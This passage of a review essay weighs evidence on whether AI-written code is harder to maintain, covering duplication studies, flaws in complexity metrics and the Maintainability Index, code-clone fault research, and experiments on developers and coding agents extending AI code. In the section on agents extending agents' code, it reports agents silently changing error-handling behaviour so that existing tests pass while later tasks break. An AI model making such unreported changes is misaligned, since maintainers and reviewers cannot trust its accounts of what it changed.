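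The fall in moved lines is harder to explain this way. If a quarter of commits were AI-assisted and moved nothing, the total would fall by only 25%, not 70%. If GitClear measured moved lines as a share of all changes, AI-assisted commits could account for the whole fall only if they averaged seven times the size of the others. Otherwise, developers must also have moved less code in commits that GitClear did not count as AI-assisted, some of which probably contained AI code that it failed to recognise. The share of AI-assisted commits in 2026 may also have been higher than a quarter, if that figure is an average for the whole period. Another cause, such as less time for maintenance, could also have contributed.

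Comparing individual developers by how much they use AI doesn't solve the problem. GitClear found that heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users, and nine times as much code that was soon rewritten or deleted, but it attributes much of the gap in output to differences in the kind of developer who uses AI most. Such differences could also affect duplication, since developers who write many new features may both use AI more and copy more code.

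### Files with comments that mention AI

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for code that programmers had labelled as AI-generated, with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They found 44,616 files that mentioned an AI tool, but many were false leads, such as a program that sends questions to ChatGPT. They filtered the files with rules about wording, gave unclear cases to a language model and decided the remainder by hand, which left 19,816 files.

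They then checked random samples. AI-generated code was present in 88 of 100 files accepted by the rules and 85 of 100 accepted by the language model, so around 13% of the files in the AI group probably don't belong there. Each label also covers a whole file, even if a person wrote most of it.

For each AI-labelled file, Mao and colleagues chose two human-written files in the same language from the same repository, with a similar number of lines where possible. Using the same repository controls for differences between projects, but because the files were also matched by length, the study provides little evidence about file length.

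Functions in the AI-labelled files were longer, averaging 8.2 statements against 5.6, but their branching was nearly the same, with a mean cyclomatic complexity of 2.62 against 2.47. This differs from the very short, simple functions that older models wrote from a description alone. Programmers had chosen, edited and kept the code in these files, and could have added whatever the first draft lacked.

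A clone detector marked 18.7% of lines in the AI-labelled files as duplicated, against 25.9% in the human files. Mislabelling can't explain this difference. If the human files mislabelled as AI were as repetitive as the other human files, removing them would lower the AI figure to about 17.6% and slightly widen the gap.

Nearly all of the gap came from copies in different files. Mao and colleagues take these copies as a sign that people reuse shared utilities and templates, but pasting a utility into several files is a substitute for reuse. The choice of human files may be a better explanation. The human files were added in commits that changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI-labelled files. Averages that high suggest that some files came from bulk uploads of libraries or whole projects, which are full of copies, as the `node_modules` folders showed. There were also almost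 twice as many human files, usually two from each match. If the detector compared files only within each group, it compared each human file with more files and was therefore more likely to find a copy.

Developers edited 2.0% of the AI-labelled files within 90 days, compared with 0.3% of the human files. The difference was small in the first week, at 0.4% against 0.2%. Bulk uploads could account for part of this gap too, because people rarely edit a library they have copied in. Even so, the extra work was confined to a small minority of the AI-labelled files.

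Programmers who disclose that they used AI may not be typical, and most of the comments named general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than coding agents. Code without such a comment may also be AI-generated. Authorship would be much clearer if tools recorded it as the code was written. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* describes an add-on, now owned by OpenAI, that links each line to the agent, model and prompt that produced it, and keeps the link when developers reorganise their commits. It can't label code written before a team installed it.

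### Because of the tools or alongside them?

| | What it compares | What counts as duplicated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | The same projects before and after adopting Cursor, relative to controls | Usually 10 statements or 100 tokens, as a share of the code | +7.0%, not significant |
| GitClear (2026) | Code from different years | Repeated runs of five or more lines | +81% |
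| Mao and colleagues | Files with and without AI labels in the same repositories | Lines matched by a clone detector | 18.7% with AI, 25.9% without |

Of the three studies, only the Cursor study can separate the effect of adopting a tool from what would have happened anyway, and it found no clear increase in the share of duplicated code. Mao and colleagues compare different files that probably served different purposes. GitClear has no comparison group, so its results show that duplication rose alongside AI use, but not why.

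The Cursor result and GitClear's could both be correct. Copies of five to nine lines might have become much more common while longer ones did not. AI tools could also have increased duplication in both the adopters and the controls that He and colleagues studied. That increase would cancel out in their comparison but still appear in an industry-wide trend. GitClear's data also run into 2026, when agents did much more of the work than during the Cursor study, which ended in August 2025. The very small change that Orlanski and colleagues found in human repositories after the start of 2024 fits the Cursor result better, although their verbosity score covers more than duplication.

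All three studies looked for matching text, so they would have missed most rewritten functions of the kind suspected in the crewAI pull requests.

Researchers could test the first explanation by counting five-line copies in the projects that He and colleagues studied. Testing the second requires teams that use no AI, which are becoming scarce. In GitKraken's *The State of AI In Engineering* (2026), a survey of 554 of the company's customers and users, 3.6% said that nobody on their team used AI coding tools. A large company could still give randomly chosen teams an agent a few months before the others and compare how many copies each group adds during those months.

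## How to read complexity metrics when comparing authors

Most complexity metrics rise with the amount of code, and the human and machine authors in these studies wrote very different amounts. The older models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, while the coding agents on LoopsBench wrote patches at least one and a half times as long as the human ones. An author can therefore score better mainly by writing less. Dividing by length introduces a different bias.

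### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index combines Halstead volume (V), cyclomatic complexity (CC) and lines of code (LOC) into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is meant to be better:

MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC) / 171, or 0 if the result is negative

Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced the original Maintainability Index in 1992. As Van Deursen (2014) explains in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, they started with a few Hewlett-Packard systems in C and Pascal, each 1,000 to 10,000 lines long. Engineers had rated each system's maintainability from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister calculated 40 metrics for every system and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. With so few systems, the match could be due to chance. Toolmakers have also applied the coefficients to other languages without recalibrating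 them.

The version above comes from Microsoft's Visual Studio and leaves out a term for comments that was in an earlier formula. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) explains that the old scale had no lower limit and that differences between negative scores weren't useful, so the company set all negative scores to zero.

Visual Studio marks any score of 20 or more green, meaning good maintainability. A 150-line function with a Halstead volume of 7,500 and a complexity of 30 would score 21 and just qualify. Microsoft's *Code metrics* explains that the thresholds were deliberately set low so that a red mark would almost certainly indicate a real problem. A green mark is therefore weak evidence of quality. In the rewriting study by Improta and colleagues, every author's average score was above 50 in every language.

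### Nine points for writing less

We can put the Python averages from that study into the formula to see where the models' higher score comes from:

| | Human | Models | Points gained by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12.76 | 6.56 | 6.3 |
| Halstead volume | 611.40 | 273.75 | 2.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.02 | 2.47 | 0.2 |
| Resulting index | 55.8 | 64.8 | 9.0 |

Branching accounts for only about 2% of the gap, although the human functions have twice as many decision points. Removing one decision point adds 0.13 points to the score, while deleting one line from a function of average human length adds about 0.8.

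Because the formula uses logarithms, halving a function's lines and volume adds 8.7 points whatever its original size. A programmer could gain about as much by splitting every function in two, without shortening the program. Leaving out necessary code also raises the score. In the earlier `load_settings` example, the three-line version fails if the file is missing, but its length alone puts it 11 points ahead of the ten-line version.

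Improta and colleagues warn against reading the models' higher scores as a sign of better engineering. They report average scores of 60.56 for human Python and 68.46 for the models. These are higher than the 55.8 and 64.8 in the table because they average the scores of individual functions, whereas the table gives the score of an average function.

If one function has 2 lines and another has 50, their mean length is 26 lines, for which the formula deducts 31 points. Scored separately, they lose 7 and 37 points, an average of 22. This difference grows as the lengths vary more. Human functions vary more in length than the models' functions, so scoring each function separately raises the human average more and narrows the gap from 9.0 to 7.9 points.

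### Dividing complexity by length

Researchers often divide complexity by lines of code to compare authors who wrote different amounts. This reverses the original result, in which the human functions were more complex. But every function's complexity score starts at 1, which adds more complexity per line to a short function than to a long one. A branchless function of 5 lines has a complexity of 0.2 per line, while one of 50 lines has 0.02. The last two columns of the table remove this effect by counting only decision points.

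| | Complexity per line, human | Complexity per line, models | Decision points per line, human | Decision points per line, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Java | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Model code has higher complexity per line in all three languages. Decision points per line are nearly equal in Python, higher for human code in Java and slightly higher for model code in C. These figures also depend on which lines we count. If we leave out each function's signature line, the Python figure is 0.26 for both human and model code, so it is reasonable to conclude that branches were about equally dense in the two.

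These figures are ratios of means, which give long functions more weight than a mean of per-function ratios would. If one function has 2 lines and a complexity of 1, and another has 38 lines and a complexity of 9, the ratio of means is 10/40, or 0.25, while the mean of the two ratios is 0.37. The study does not report the mean of per-function ratios.

The bias towards short functions is common. Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Debate*, examined about 730,000 Java methods from 47 open-source projects. When they divided metrics by method size, complexity per line was usually higher in small methods, while some other metrics stayed higher in large ones. They had expected the division to remove the correlation with size.

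Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024), in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, relied on complexity per line when they compared C code by GPT-4o with human code for the same tasks. These are their averages per file:

| | Lines | Complexity | Complexity per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 LeetCode problems, human | 29.6 | 8.10 | 0.28 |
| 202 LeetCode problems, GPT-4o | 23.6 | 7.37 | 0.33 |
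| 18 data structures and algorithms, human | 192.1 | 34.5 | 0.17 |
| 18 data structures and algorithms, GPT-4o | 103.5 | 25.7 | 0.21 |

They consider complexity per line the better guide to how hard typical code is to understand and maintain, and conclude that GPT-4o's code is usually more complex. However, one of their examples shows a weakness in this measure. The human code for building a graph checks its input with the line `assert(V >= 0);`, which GPT-4o left out. A tool that counts keywords such as `if` and `while` does not count that line as a decision, so adding the check lowers the complexity per line. Part of GPT-4o's higher figure may therefore come from missing safety checks rather than more complicated logic.

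Layout also affects complexity per line, which fell by 11.3% when Chong and colleagues asked GPT-4o for shorter lines and rose by 18.4% when they asked for fewer lines.

### Comparing functions of the same length

A better approach is to compare a model's functions with human functions of the same length. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, provide a rough baseline from 6.3 million C functions. The straight line that best fits their data is:

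complexity = 1.70 + 0.16 × lines

This predicts a complexity of 5.9 for 26.41 lines, the human average in the rewriting study, which is close to the 5.97 that Improta and colleagues measured. We can use the same linear relationship to estimate how complex human functions would be at each model's average length.

| C code | Mean lines | Complexity expected from length | Actual complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
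| gpt-oss-20B | 14.51 | 4.0 | 4.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.51 | 3.7 | 3.21 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.05 | 2.8 | 1.99 |
| Average of the three | 11.36 | 3.5 | 3.29 |

On average, the models' code branched about as much as we would expect for functions of that length, but gpt-oss-20B's code branched more than expected and the other two models' code branched less. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different functions and tools, and many functions branch much more or less than their length predicts. Improta and colleagues could make a more reliable comparison by matching functions of equal length in their own data.

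Researchers have long disagreed about whether complexity metrics add any information to a line count. They usually test this with R², the share of the variation in complexity that a linear fit to length accounts for. Landman and colleagues found an R² of 0.40 for 17.6 million Java methods and 0.43 for C (corrected from 0.44 in their 2017 *Corrigendum*). Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had found values above 0.5, and some above 0.9.

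*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports an R² of 0.925 between the number of decisions and the number of executable lines in one mature library, with about one decision for every four lines. It likens measuring both to taking a temperature in Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But its author forced the fitted line through zero, and statistical software usually calculates R² for such lines with a different formula that gives a higher value.

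Grouping functions also inflates the correlation between size and complexity. Landman and colleagues describe a 1984 study that found no correlation across 517 individual modules. Sorting the modules into five groups by size and averaging the complexity in each gave an R² of 0.94. A few enormous functions can lower the correlation. When Landman and colleagues removed the longest 0.005% of C functions, R² rose from 0.43 to about 0.63. Some of the longest functions were clearly the output of code generators.

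A *rank correlation* is less sensitive to such extremes because it compares only the order of the functions. It is 1 if sorting the functions by length and by complexity gives the same order, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The rank correlation between length and complexity was 0.80 in Java and 0.83 in C, but only 0.33 among the longest 1% of Java methods, which have at least 77 lines. Complexity therefore adds the most information to a line count when functions are long, like the `main` functions that coding agents kept extending.

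### Complexity and defects after adjusting for size

Improta and colleagues also tested whether functions with worse scores on these metrics had more defects, as counted by static analysis. In human-written Java code, the rank correlation between complexity and the number of defects was about 0.49. The correlation with length was higher, at 0.55, because longer code contains more for the checker to flag.

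To separate the two, they used *partial rank correlation*. In principle, it works like this:

1. Rank the functions by length, by complexity and by number of defects.
2. Use each function's length rank to predict its complexity rank and its defect rank.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual ranks, which leaves the part of each that length does not account for.
4. Correlate what is left of complexity with what is left of defects.

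We can get the same result directly from the three ordinary correlations. If r(c,d) is the correlation between complexity and defects, r(c,l) between complexity and length, and r(d,l) between defects and length, then:

adjusted r = [r(c,d) − r(c,l) × r(d,l)] / √[(1 − r(c,l)²) × (1 − r(d,l)²)]

Improta and colleagues don't report r(c,l), but Landman and colleagues' value of 0.80 for Java is a reasonable substitute. The adjusted correlation is then (0.49 − 0.80 × 0.55) / √(0.36 × 0.6975), or about 0.10. Improta and colleagues calculated a similar value, 0.13, from their own data.

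| Human Java code | Correlation with defects | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Maximum nesting depth | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For complexity and defects, it drops from 24% to less than 2%. The Maintainability Index had no useful relationship with defects beyond what length provided. Security warnings were also hard to predict, with no adjusted correlation above 0.21 in either direction for any author or language.

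Even the remaining 0.13 may be partly circular, because the Java checker has rules against high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, and violations of these rules made up 14% of the defects in the human code. In C, functions with more parameters had more interface defects, with an adjusted correlation of 0.56 for human code. Most of those defects came from a rule about neighbouring parameters of similar types, which a programmer could easily swap by mistake, and a function needs at least two parameters to break that rule.

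### Can an adjustment remove too much?

Adjusting for length can hide a real effect of branching. Suppose a function has to read three file formats. Each format needs its own branch and several lines of code, so the branches make the function long. If the function has more defects, the adjustment attributes most of them to length. The adjusted correlation shows only whether, among functions of similar length, those with more branches have more defects. It doesn't measure how many defects a programmer would avoid by supporting one format instead of three.

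The same problem affects comparisons between authors. If two functions do the same job and one is half as long, its brevity may be a real advantage that adjusting for length would discard. If the shorter function does only half the job, adjusting for length is more reasonable, but it still doesn't show what is missing.

Researchers nevertheless need to adjust for size when they test whether a metric adds anything to a line count. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *the confounding effect of class size* (2011), a 2001 study by El Emam and colleagues repeated earlier tests of complexity metrics while controlling for size, and concluded that such studies should always do so.

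Results after adjusting for size depend on which outcome is measured. Chowdhury and colleagues used regression to account for size and found that code metrics still helped predict how much Java methods would change. The 2019 study of a mature library found no support for the usual claims that link metrics to defects. These results don't contradict each other, because static analysis warnings, recorded bugs and later edits are different outcomes. A method may be edited often because it is badly written or because customers keep asking to extend the feature it belongs to.

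### Predictability and defects

With names masked, the older models' code was structurally easier to predict than the human code. This would be an advantage if predictable code had fewer defects, but in human code the two were only very weakly associated. After Improta and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation between unpredictability and defects was 0.06 in Python and Java and 0.05 in C. Each accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in defects.

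In Python, the relationship was reversed for two models, whose most predictable code had more defects (−0.18 for DeepSeek-Coder and −0.14 for Qwen2.5-Coder). For DeepSeek-Coder, this is likely because it often wraps a function in a small class, and the wrapper looks much the same each time and triggers the same design warnings. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the reversal was strongest in the category that includes unused parameters.

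DeepSeek-Coder's wrappers also made the Maintainability Index misleading. In Python, the model's answers that scored higher on the index tended to have more class-design warnings (adjusted correlation 0.49). This pattern comes from the wrappers one model adds, and it disappeared in C, which has no classes. Improta and colleagues don't conclude from it that simple code is generally worse.

### Metrics and human understanding

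Complexity metrics are meant to indicate how hard code is for people to understand, but they leave out much of what a reader needs. Renaming every variable in a program to `v1`, `v2`, `v3` and so on would make it much harder to read without changing its line count, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume or Maintainability Index. A 2025 study by Hao and colleagues, cited by Improta and colleagues, found that no single metric fully captures how hard programmers find code to understand. Combining measures of size, branching and Halstead complexity improved the predictions.

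Cognitive complexity, the measure that rose in projects after they adopted Cursor, gives extra weight to nested branches and is meant to match human experience more closely. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, developers needed less time to read code that followed certain rules, such as limiting nesting, but this doesn't show that a penalty for nesting improves on a line count. Chowdhury and colleagues checked the published data and found that the code that broke the rules was also much longer, which could explain the slower reading. Researchers could test the effect of nesting alone by giving developers nested and flat versions of equal length that do the same thing.

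Van Deursen describes a 2012 study that kept the task constant. Four companies had independently built the same application, and researchers compared several metrics with how maintainable each system was. They concluded that people underrate size as a measure of maintainability and overrate more sophisticated metrics. Four systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but a similar study could have people and coding agents build the same application and then ask other developers to extend each version.

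### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Give both authors the same behaviour to implement, including the special cases. A difference in length is then a finding in its own right, and researchers don't need to adjust for it.

2. Check correctness with the same tests, and compare complexity only on tasks that both authors solved. All of the human LeetCode solutions in Chong and colleagues' study had passed the site's tests, but 12.4% of GPT-4o's failed. Simply dropping failed answers isn't enough, because a weak model's remaining answers are mostly to easy tasks. Its average would then look simple next to human solutions for the full set.

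3. Measure the whole program as well as each function, because splitting functions lowers the averages but hardly changes the totals.

4. Show the distribution as well as the average. In Landman and colleagues' Java data, the mean method has 9.4 lines and the median has 3. Van Deursen warns that averages can hide the riskiest parts of a program. If nine functions have a Maintainability Index of 70 and one has 5, the average is a comfortable 63.5. The median, the highest few percent and the number of functions with a complexity above 10 would together give a much better picture.

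5. Measure duplication separately, because copying every function would leave average length, average complexity and complexity per line unchanged.

6. Name the language, the model and the measuring tool. About 14% of the C functions in Landman and colleagues' data exceed the usual complexity limit of 10, compared with 3% of the Java methods, so pooling languages can create a difference between authors who used them in different proportions. Tools also disagree about which constructs count as decisions, so both authors' code should go through the same tool with the same settings.

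## What the differences show about maintainability

A program is maintainable if later changes to it are quick, cheap and unlikely to introduce errors. Length, branching and duplication describe the code itself, so they tell us about maintainability only if they predict how later changes turn out. For duplication, the usual argument that they do has four steps:

1. Language models duplicate more code than people do.
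2. Whoever maintains the code later will change one copy and forget the others.
3. Some of the resulting differences are faults.
4. Finding and fixing those faults makes maintenance more expensive.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Coding agents duplicated a lot of code in programs they built from scratch, but projects that adopted Cursor showed no clear rise in the share of duplicated code. The second and third steps apply to any duplicated code, and researchers tested them on human code long before language models wrote much code.

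### Copies that drift apart

In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017, first published in 2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues looked for faults in five systems already in use. Three were C# programs at the reinsurer Munich Re, one was a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer, and one was an open-source Java program. Their detector matched stretches of at least 10 statements (20 in Cobol) and allowed a few statements to differ. After removing false alarms, the researchers showed the systems' developers each group of copies that weren't identical. The developers judged whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault.

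| | Groups of clones |
|---|---|
| All | 1,427 |
| Copies differ | 724 |
| Difference was unintentional | 203 |
| Difference is a fault | 107 |

About half of the unintentional differences were faults, and about one clone group in 13 contained a confirmed fault. Seventeen of the 107 faults could crash the program or lose data, and another 44 caused behaviour visible to users. For example, somebody had added a check for a missing list to one copy of a function but not to the other, which could still crash. The true number of faults may be higher, because the developers looked for faults only in unintentional differences and treated unclear cases as harmless.

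These results support the second and third steps, but they don't show that cloned code is more faulty than other code. Juergens and colleagues found an average of 48 faults per thousand lines on which the copies differed, near the top of the range of 0.1 to 50 they cite for ordinary software. However, faults of this kind can only be in lines that differ, so the density is bound to look high.

We can instead compare the 107 faults with the total size of the systems, 1.74 million lines. At 0.1 faults per thousand lines, the systems would contain about 174 faults, and differing clones would account for 61% of them. At 50 faults per thousand lines, they would account for about 0.1%. A team deciding whether to spend time removing clones would need to know where its own system falls in that range.

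Several earlier studies had found little sign of harm from cloning. Krinke found that only half of the clones in several open-source systems changed consistently and that few of the others were made consistent later, which suggests that many copies had become independent. Lozano and Wermelinger found no systematic link between cloning and how easy code was to change. Juergens and colleagues object that such studies relied on indirect measures such as change histories, in which a forgotten fix looks the same as a deliberate difference. This is a good reason to trust the developers' judgements over the histories, although the histories cover ordinary changes as well as faults.

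A copy seems less likely to cause trouble when the maintainer knows about it. The Cobol developers routinely searched for duplicates before changing anything, and only 10% of the differing groups in their system were unintentional, compared with about 30% in the others. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) reports a similar pattern in three Java systems at one company. Of the type 3 clones, 17% contained faults, but the developers had changed most of these clones at the same time and fixed half of the faults consistently. The study found only a weak relationship between type 3 clones and faults, and suggests that the developers' awareness of the clones may explain this.

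An agent that keeps no memory between sessions has no record of where code was copied, but it can search a whole project in seconds. If the copies share their text, searching for the faulty line will find them all. That search would miss duplicates that an agent had rewritten from scratch, so they could be riskier than pasted copies, though neither clone study tested this.

### Warnings in short exercises

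Model-written code sometimes does better than human code in static analysis. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) used SonarQube to compare GPT-4o's solutions to Python exercises at three levels of difficulty with human solutions. The model's code had fewer bugs overall and needed less effort to repair. On the hardest problems, which came from programming competitions, it sometimes had structural faults that the human code did not.

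The bugs in this study are patterns that SonarQube flags, and the repair effort is the tool's estimate of how long a fix would take. Nobody repaired or extended the programs. In one of the three set-ups, the prompt contained human solutions to the same exercise, so the model could have borrowed their structure.

Exercises of this kind reveal little about long-lived systems because they leave out most of what makes maintenance hard. A contest solution has no other files whose functions it could duplicate, no other code depends on it, and its requirements never change.

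Duplication becomes visible in larger programs. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to build ten applications averaging 16,965 lines, with a person guiding the work feature by feature. The applications scored 91% for functional correctness in manual checks, but duplicated code was among their most common design problems. The study has no human-built versions, so it doesn't show that people would have duplicated less code.

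### People extending code written with AI help

The most direct test is to time developers as they change both kinds of code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, the other 75 each received one of these solutions at random and, without AI, extended the recipe search further, to handle costs.

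| Second phase | Code written with AI help | Code written without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeScene, the company where Borg works, owns *CodeHealth*, a score that falls as a tool finds more design flaws. None of the differences was statistically significant. For time, p was 0.56, and the 95% interval ranged from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code.

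That interval does not rule out a substantial slowdown, since 38 extra minutes would be more than a fifth of the time the other group took. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also imprecise. About half of all participants took breaks or worked over several sessions, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates.

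Random assignment made the second-phase groups comparable, but not the developers whose code they received. Developers who preferred working with AI wrote the AI-assisted solutions, and more of these developers were Java beginners. A further analysis that adjusted for Java skill and AI experience also found no clear effect on time.

The overall CodeHealth score hides some differences. Of the people extending AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of those extending unassisted code. But the latter more often introduced functions that passed around many plain numbers and strings. Both groups added duplication at almost the same rate, about one case for every ten solutions.

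The experiment therefore found no sign of a large maintenance penalty, but it hardly tests the argument about duplication. The original application had only about 2,500 lines and each solution added a single feature, so little duplicated code could accumulate. The participants also worked in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. An equivalent experiment with agents would need many developers to extend the agents' code, and would be more informative if each project had already been through several rounds of changes.

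### Review and production at one company

Company data can cover far more code, although nobody controls who writes what. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, followed 3.52 million changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools recorded which characters came from AI as developers wrote the code, so the researchers didn't have to guess authorship later. The AI share of new code rose from 29% to 69% during the year.

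AI-generated C++ changes received 1.92 times as many blocking comment threads (those the author must resolve before submitting) as human-written ones. They took 1.19 times as long to merge, and their builds failed about 1.3 times as often. But the review figures aren't adjusted for size, and the median AI-generated change was 89 lines long, compared with 33 for human ones. If objections rose in proportion to length, we would expect about 2.7 times as many threads. Reviewers may therefore have objected less often per line to the AI-generated code, even though each change took more of their time.

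Developers reverted AI-generated changes at about 0.9 times the rate for human-written changes. A revert undoes a change, usually because something has broken, so a low revert rate is good evidence that review and testing caught most serious errors. But code can work for years and still be hard to extend.

The AI-generated code had only 8% more maintainability warnings per line than the human code. The excess came from warnings about dependencies between files, nearly all of which concerned routine choices about which header files to include and what to define in them. Warnings about unneeded code and about complex structure were both slightly less frequent than in the human code.

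AI-generated code contained about twice as many loops as human code and called standard library functions less often, which is the clearest sign of weaker reuse. Tran and colleagues report 30% to 40% fewer library calls in their text, but a ratio in their results implies about 60% fewer. The earlier `sum_prices` function is an example of this kind of code. Writing out loops instead of calling library functions may also make programs slower. Over the year, the processor use of functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people.

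Developers chose when to use AI, so the two groups of changes may have involved different tasks. The tools also improved during the year, so the averages combine results from early code completion and later agents. Because the study measured neither duplication nor the effort of later changes, it can't show whether the AI-generated code will be harder to maintain.

### Agents extending agents' code

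If agents take over most maintenance, it might matter less whether people find the code hard to read. Two experiments have tested whether agents do worse when they build on agent-written code.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started from 1,377 benchmark tasks based on real projects. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the functions that the task would change and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewrite only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour and did not already solve the task. The same agent then attempted the task twice, once with its own version of the functions and once with the original human version.

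Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower with agent-written code than with human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain, 6.2 points, was a difference of one task in a set of 16. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those it was the human-written one.

The complexity and length of the rewritten functions did not predict which version would succeed. Changes to input checks and error handling did. In this invented example, the human version comes first and the agent's second:

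```python
return item.price

return getattr(item, "price", None)
```

If an item has no price, the first line stops with an error and the second returns an empty value. Both can pass the existing tests, but a later task may depend on the error. When an agent had made this kind of change, the odds that only the human version would succeed, rather than only the agent's, were 1.83 times as high as when it had not. An AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change.

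The comparison somewhat favours the human code, because the tests for the later task come from the original project and fit the way its developers handled errors. But in a real project, other code would also rely on that behaviour, so an agent that silently changes it still creates a maintenance problem.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Five coding systems with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. In the middle columns of the table, an attempt counts as successful only if it completed the new task and passed all tests from the earlier changes.

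| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from own code | Difference in new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Agents did worse on their own code mainly because it was already broken. They almost never repaired the old failures, and they solved fewer of the new tasks even when the earlier tests were ignored (last column). When their earlier code worked, they did about as well as they did on the developers' code. In the 325 cases where the agent succeeded with both its own code and the developers', it typically used about 3% more tokens on its own.

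This result may be compatible with that of Patel and colleagues, whose agents performed worse even though the rewritten functions had passed the existing tests. The 95% interval for the −1.4 points runs from −4.0 to +1.1, so the second experiment does not rule out a loss as large as several of those in the first. Both results suggest that wrong or altered behaviour causes agents more trouble than length or complexity does.

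Duplication had little time to accumulate in either experiment. The developers' patches in the study by Pan and colleagues changed a median of 17 lines, and each sequence had only three steps. The digital circuit program would be a harder test, because Claude Opus 4.5 extended it over many checkpoints and left near-copies of code behind.

### What messy code costs an agent

An agent may succeed on messy code but cost more because it uses more tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) measured this with six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far fewer SonarQube warnings. An agent created three of the pairs by making a clean project messier, which it did by copying logic, adding dead code and merging helper functions into their callers. It created the other three by cleaning up a messy project. Claude Code,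 running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

The agent succeeded about as often on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The saving depended on the task. For changes that spanned several modules, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on the cleaner code, but for changes inside one complex function or class it read 1.8% more. In one project, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens on a task there. In another project, the clean-up had added helpers around the main logic without simplifying it, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

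Token use also varied a lot by chance. Across ten identical attempts, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. On six control tasks, set in places where the two versions were the same, the agent still read 3.8% more tokens in the "cleaner" version. An average reduction of 7.1% is therefore plausible but uncertain. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, and they chose the projects and wrote the tasks.

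Even if the saving is real, a clean-up may use more tokens than it saves. If tidying a module takes as many tokens as one ordinary task, and each later task in that module uses 7.1% fewer, the team would need about 14 later tasks to break even. Writing tidy code from the start would be better, provided that it takes little extra work.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 pull requests written by agents and found a link between code quality and the cost of having agents review the code. It leaves open how much of the link is due to file size, since lower-scoring files may be longer. In SlopCodeBench, the cost of the next checkpoint was more closely related to the length of the program than to structural erosion. Duplicated code might therefore raise costs mainly by giving agents more to read.

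According to the same study, CodeHealth was calibrated on human effort, and some flaws may not hinder an agent. A function too long for a person to keep in mind may be no trouble for a model that can read all of it at once. To find out which flaws matter to agents, the study proposes varying one flaw at a time in otherwise identical code. For duplication, researchers could put the same bug in one, two or five copies of a function, some pasted and some rewritten, and tell an agent about the bug in only one of them. Counting the copies the agent fixes and the tokens it uses would test whether the second step of the argument holds for machine maintainers.
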